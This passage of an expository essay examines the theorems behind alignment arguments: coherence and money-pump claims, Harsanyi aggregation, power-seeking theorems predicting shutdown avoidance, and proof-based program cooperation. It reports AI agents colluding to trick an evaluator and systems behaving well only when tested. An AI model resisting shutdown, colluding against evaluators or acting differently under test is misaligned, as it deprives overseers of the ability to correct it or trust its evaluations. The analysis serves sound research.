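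Density counts as a hidden assumption here because Cox plainly had a continuous range of beliefs in mind. The case is borderline, though, because without some such condition the theorem is false for finite problems, which are the ordinary ones in computing. Halpern found the fault by hand. A proof assistant would also have exposed it, because it would have rejected Cox's step from the combinations of numbers that occur to all combinations.

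Cox's theorem is about beliefs, not preferences, so even the repaired version doesn't imply that anyone maximizes expected utility. For Yudkowsky's purposes, this limitation matters more than the repair.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose an AI system acts for Ann and Ben. All three rank lotteries by expected utility, and the system is indifferent between two lotteries whenever Ann and Ben both are. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that the system's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant.

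With finitely many outcomes, the proof uses one lemma from linear algebra, which is that a linear function that is zero wherever several others are all zero must be a weighted sum of them. The lemma applies because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, and any change of lottery that leaves Ann's and Ben's expected utilities the same also leaves the system's the same.

Harsanyi's own argument missed a case. He defined Ann's weight as the system's utility when hers is 1 and everyone else's is 0, which assumes that some lottery produces those utilities. No lottery does if Ann and Ben have identical tastes. The theorem still holds, but the weights are no longer unique. A system that shares their tastes could give them weights of 1 and 0, ½ each, or even 2 and −1. From 1979 onwards, Zoltan Domotor, Kim Border, Peter Fishburn and others published proofs that cover this case.

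The last pair of weights points to another weakness. A system whose utility is Ann's minus Ben's is indifferent whenever both of them are, so it meets Harsanyi's condition while working against Ben. Later versions of the theorem add conditions to get the conclusion people usually want:

| Condition | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| The system is indifferent whenever everyone is | Weights exist, but some may be negative |
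| If everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does the system | Weights exist with none negative |
| In addition, if anyone strictly prefers p, so does the system | Weights exist that are all positive |
| For each person, some pair of lotteries matters to them alone | The weights are unique |

These conditions are easy to accept for a system that is supposed to help everyone. A harder problem is that real people disagree about the facts, whereas the theorem's lotteries have agreed probabilities. Suppose a system has £100 to divide between Ann and Ben, who each care only about their own expected money. Ann is 90% sure it will rain tomorrow, and Ben is 90% sure it won't. An even split gives each £50. If Ann gets everything when it rains and Ben gets everything when it doesn't, each expects £90, so both prefer the bet to the even split.

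A system that maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights has no reason to choose the bet. If the weights are equal, every division of the £100 scores the same, whatever the chance of rain. If they are unequal, the system gives everything to the person with the larger weight. Critch and Russell proved a more general theorem for such cases. In their theorem, the weights shift over time towards the people whose predictions turn out better. Economists had studied similar conflicts since the 1970s.

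A proof assistant would not have rejected the original theorem on these grounds, because the theorem is correct for people who agree on the probabilities. The theorem also doesn't settle whose interests should count for more. Doubling all of Ann's utility numbers and halving her weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so the weights mean little until someone decides how to compare her utility with Ben's.

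### Coherence arguments and the missing theorem

If Cleo prefers a concert to a film, the film to staying at home, and home to the concert, a trader can charge her a penny for each swap and bring her back to where she started, three pennies poorer. This is a *money pump*. Omohundro and Yudkowsky argue that any agent, meaning any person or system that makes choices, will end up worse off by its own standards if it doesn't act as an expected-utility maximizer. Yudkowsky refers to a "large family of coherence theorems" that points to this conclusion. Capable AI systems would presumably avoid such losses, so they should maximize expected utility. Many authors then predict that these systems will also gather resources and resist being shut down.

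The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no known theorem supports the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and a similar one by Savage derive expected utility from axioms, and neither theorem involves avoidable losses. The Dutch book theorems show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but like Cox's theorem, they constrain only beliefs. The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the first step.

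Wald's theorem is about policies whose results depend on unknown circumstances. A policy is *dominated* if another does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. Roughly, the undominated policies are those that maximize expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the circumstances. Suppose there are three policies:

| Policy | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry |
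|---|---|---|
| Umbrella stall | 3 | 0 |
| Ice-cream stall | 0 | 3 |
| Stay home | 1 | 1 |

Neither stall dominates staying home, but no probability of rain makes staying home best, since one of the stalls always has an expected utility of at least 1½. The theorem avoids this counterexample by allowing random choices. Tossing a coin to choose a stall has an expected utility of 1½ in either weather, so it dominates staying home. With these mixtures, the possible results form a convex shape, and every undominated policy lies on its upper edge. The slope of the edge at that point gives the probabilities.

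One-sentence summaries tend to drop such conditions. Thornley describes the undominated policies as exactly those that are best for some probabilities that are *all positive*. That is right if there are finitely many policies and mixtures of them are also allowed. It can fail if, for example, the possible pairs of payoffs in rain and in dry weather form a quarter circle of radius 1. The policy that gives 1 in the rain and 0 otherwise is then undominated, but it is best only for someone who gives dry weather zero probability. A formal statement would have to include both conditions.

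Thornley objects to a different assumption, completeness. The theorem begins with utilities for every result, so it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete. Ann, in the section on games, preferred a film with popcorn to the same film without it, but had no preference between either and a concert. Thornley calls such a relation a *preferential gap*. It differs from indifference, because if Ann were indifferent between the plain film and the concert, she would prefer the film with popcorn to the concert. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) notes that Robert Aumann considered completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. The paper proves that, under suitable axioms, a family of utility functions can describe an agent with gaps.

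There is a money pump against gaps too. Ann has a ticket for the film with popcorn. Someone offers to swap it for the concert, and then to swap the concert for the plain film. She has no objection to either swap, but accepting both leaves her with something worse than she had. Thornley replies that she can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She then refuses the second swap, which doesn't go against her preferences because she doesn't prefer the plain film to the concert. Thornley proves that the rule never requires her to act against a preference, provided her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance, and she can reason by backward induction.

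John Wentworth suggested the simpler rule of trading only for something strictly better. Thornley points out that this rule can make someone miss a better option. If Ann starts with the plain film, she refuses to exchange it for the concert, and so never gets the chance to exchange the concert for the film with popcorn.

In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructs a money pump in which the agent's preferences force each losing step. The construction assumes that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, whereas under Thornley's rule the agent's choice also depends on options it has already rejected. Whether considering rejected options is rational is debatable, but a capable AI system might do it, so the money pump doesn't reliably predict how such a system will behave.

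### The replies to Thornley

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that theorems always have assumptions, and proved a small coherence theorem. It uses a function that gives the amount an agent would pay to swap any situation for any other, and assumes that no round trip of swaps costs the agent money overall. It follows that an agent that would pay to go from one situation to a second, and from the second to a third, must demand payment to go from the third back to the first. Shah pointed out that completeness is built into the function, which has a value for every pair of situations. In Lean, that assumption would be part of the function's type, not a listed hypothesis, so a reader could easily miss it, as with the partitions in Aumann's theorem.

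Shah's assumption has a stronger consequence. We can pick a starting situation and define each situation's utility as the largest total that the agent would pay along any route to it. This is well defined because round trips never add to the total. The agent then never pays more for a swap than the utility it gains, so avoiding money pumps does imply *some* kind of utility function. But this result falls well short of expected utility, because it involves no lotteries and allows an agent to demand payment for a swap in either direction, as someone with a preferential gap might.

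Another critic, in a comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, wrote that the same reasoning would show that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since nobody has proved that Arrow's assumptions always hold. The comparison works only in part, because people who cite Arrow's theorem usually name its conditions, and its conclusion covers only the voting rules that satisfy them. The coherence argument draws a conclusion about all capable agents, so it has to show that they satisfy completeness.

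Shah also objected that an English summary can't mention every assumption, so it is unfair to read one literally. That is a reasonable defence of a summary, but not of an argument that depends on the omitted assumption. Thornley also found the omission in a proof, Omohundro's 2007 attempt to derive the expected utility theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities. The proof leaves out completeness and continuity. It also treats a lack of cycles as transitivity, although Ann's preferences can be free of cycles without being transitive in the sense the theorem requires. Formalizing the proof would have exposed these hidden assumptions.

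Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker version of the argument, that coherence creates pressure towards goal-directed behaviour without making it inevitable. But AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* warns that this pressure may be too weak to matter and that it acts only on systems that have preferences. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, concludes that the simple argument from avoiding exploitation fails, though he thinks the way it fails is instructive.

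Whether capable systems will have preferential gaps is an open empirical question, and some researchers hope they will. Thornley has proposed using gaps to build systems that don't resist shutdown, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safety requires incomplete preferences. If the coherence argument worked, these proposals would be unstable, because systems would lose their gaps as they became more capable. Li lists AI alignment among the applications of the Lean proof of the expected utility theorem, and calls completeness an idealization. The proof establishes what follows from completeness but can't be used to determine whether an AI system's preferences are complete.

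### Power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that for most goals, in a certain sense of "most", the best plan keeps options open. Suppose an AI system can either shut down at once or enter a room that leads to any of three other final states, and each of the four final states has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and in 18 of them the largest reward lies beyond the room, so the best plan avoids shutdown in three quarters of the cases. The general theorems extend this counting argument to much larger environments with a similar structure.

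Critics object to how people apply the theorem, but they have not found an important error in its mathematics. The theorem counts every assignment of rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately. If they reward prompt shutdown, the system is in one of the other six cases. The theorem is also about *optimal* plans, and training a neural network doesn't necessarily produce one. Turner has since warned against reading the result as a prediction about trained networks.

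Later theorems each turn part of the informal step into mathematics, and each relies on a new assumption about what training does. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimal plans with a broad class of decision procedures. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) proved that a trained system is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, assuming it has learned one of the goals consistent with its training rewards.

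### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does. The outcome can change if the players are programs that read each other's code before choosing. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) built programs that cooperate with each other even when their code differs, and never cooperate with a defector.

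Critch and colleagues studied versions with limited computing power. Their program DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When DUPOC plays a copy of itself, each copy seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and staff what would happen, and about 95% guessed that the search would fail and the program would defect.

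Both copies cooperate if k is large enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic that a formal system can prove P if it can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true". Let P be the claim that the two copies cooperate. If there were a short enough proof of P, both copies would find it and cooperate, making P true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that such a proof exists.

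*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) presents a Lean version of this theory. AI agents wrote most of its approximately 159,000 lines over about two months. The formalization corrected an earlier claim about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". This statement looks false against a program that always cooperates, so Critch and colleagues set the match as an easy exercise, with the answer that both cooperate.

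But in logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If DIMCID defects, the conditional statement is therefore true whatever the opponent does. So a proof that DIMCID defects leads to a proof of that statement, which makes DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID, which was meant to pre-empt exploitation, defects against everyone once k is large enough. Critch and colleagues had used the same reasoning correctly in the next exercise, where DIMCID plays itself. On the scale used here, the answer to the earlier exercise is a false statement, though none of the paper's theorems depends on it. The refutation is short enough that a careful reader could have found it without Lean.

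Duclaux and colleagues also made progress on matches that the 2022 paper had left open. CUPOD, the reverse of DUPOC, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

| Match | In the 2022 paper | In the Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| DIMCID against a constant cooperator | Both cooperate | DIMCID defects |
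| DUPOC against CUPOD | Conjecture: DUPOC defects, CUPOD cooperates | Confirmed |
| DUPOC against DIMCID | Open | Both defect |
| CUPOD against CIMCIC | Open, with three possible outcomes | Depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs |

The proof for DUPOC and CUPOD uses symmetry. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, so one might expect them to make opposite choices. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC must then defect and CUPOD cooperate. Critch and colleagues had considered and rejected this argument because exchanging the two words might change which statements have short proofs. Duclaux and colleagues made the argument work by designing a proof system in which the exchange never changes the length of a proof. The 2022 paper left the choice of proof system open, so the answer could in principle be different in another system.

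Formalization also weakened an assumption. Critch and colleagues assume that the system can verify a proof in a number of steps proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a much looser bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that this is enough. That part alone took 96,000 lines. To trust the results, a reader needs to check ten definitions.

An earlier project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covers nine programs and also describes itself as the first Lean formalization of the subject. The project proved all 45 outcomes by hand in Lean, and its AI system then independently proved 40 of them.

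The application to real AI systems is much less certain. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems assigned to check each other might collude. They mention reports that OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, some ending their own runs to get information for others. Nothing suggests that those agents read each other's code and searched for proofs. The paper also proves that the effect disappears if each program can change what it does without changing what its opponent sees. The equilibrium outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect. A system that behaves well only when it recognizes a test is similar, because its evaluators don't see how it behaves otherwise.

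For the case where programs have only partial information about each other, the paper relies on simulations of eight programs. When a program needed to be 80% confident before cooperating, full cooperation became possible once the information removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but not at 47%. When programs required certainty, only complete transparency was enough. The paper acknowledges that much work remains before such results apply to large neural networks.

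### Faults in the theorems and faults in their use

The table lists the two kinds of fault separately. "None known" means that no formalization or fault has become well known, though an obscure one may exist.

| Result | Formalized? | Fault in the mathematics, and who found it | Grade | What the alignment argument still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theorem | Isabelle, Lean | Independence missing from the 1944 axioms (economists) | Hidden assumption | AI systems with complete preferences |
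| Omohundro's money-pump derivation | None known | Completeness and continuity missing (Thornley) | Hidden assumption | A reason to expect completeness |
| Complete class theorem | None known | Short summaries omit its conditions on policies | Hidden assumption, in the summaries only | A system that already has utilities |
| Cox's theorem | None known | Fails for finitely many possibilities (Halpern) | Hidden assumption | A separate argument about preferences |
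| Harsanyi's theorem | None known | Proof omits people with the same tastes (later economists) | Missing case | Agreed probabilities and a way to choose weights |
| Arrow's theorem | Isabelle, Mizar | Cases missing from short proofs (Nipkow, using Isabelle); 1951 version too weak (Blau) | Missing case; false statement | A method that uses only rankings and meets Arrow's conditions |
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem | Isabelle | Omissions in a textbook proof (Nipkow, using Isabelle) | Mostly gaps | A method that picks one winner without using chance |
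| Aumann's theorem | Lean | One step asserted without proof (Green) | Gap | A common prior and common knowledge |
| Power-seeking theorems | None known | None known | None | Evidence about the goals that training produces |
| Cooperation between programs | Lean | Wrong answer to an exercise (Duclaux and colleagues) | False statement | Systems that can prove things about each other |

The table lists a mathematical fault for nine of the ten theorems, but most of these faults had little effect on the alignment arguments. For example, a short proof of Arrow's theorem skipped two cases, which is no reason to reconsider voting on AI behaviour. The exception is Omohundro's derivation, where the missing assumption is the point in dispute.

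An entry in the last column is a fault only if an author overlooks it. Critch and Russell cite Harsanyi's theorem to correct its use, and Duclaux and colleagues say plainly how far their programs are from real systems. But a single mistake in using a theorem can spread to many texts. Thornley quotes 14 papers, posts and web pages that make, or seem to make, the same claim about coherence. Even if critics are right that some of the quotations are only loose summaries, this mistake probably appears in more texts than any of the mathematical faults. It has also mattered more, because it led researchers to neglect designs with incomplete preferences.

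Formalization can help a little with such mistakes. A Lean version of the expected utility theorem lists completeness as an assumption, so anyone who compares it with "capable agents maximize expected utility" can see that this assumption is missing from the slogan. Only evidence about a particular AI system can show whether that system satisfies the assumption.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes collecting such evidence by using theorems as tests. Afriat's theorem, for example, gives a condition that a buyer's choices must meet to be consistent with maximizing a utility function. Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and an AI model with £10 buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. When the prices are swapped, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only £8, so no utility function for which more is better can explain both choices. A model that fails this test doesn't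 maximize utility in that setting. A pass is weaker evidence, because a model with preferential gaps would also pass if it always settled them the same way.
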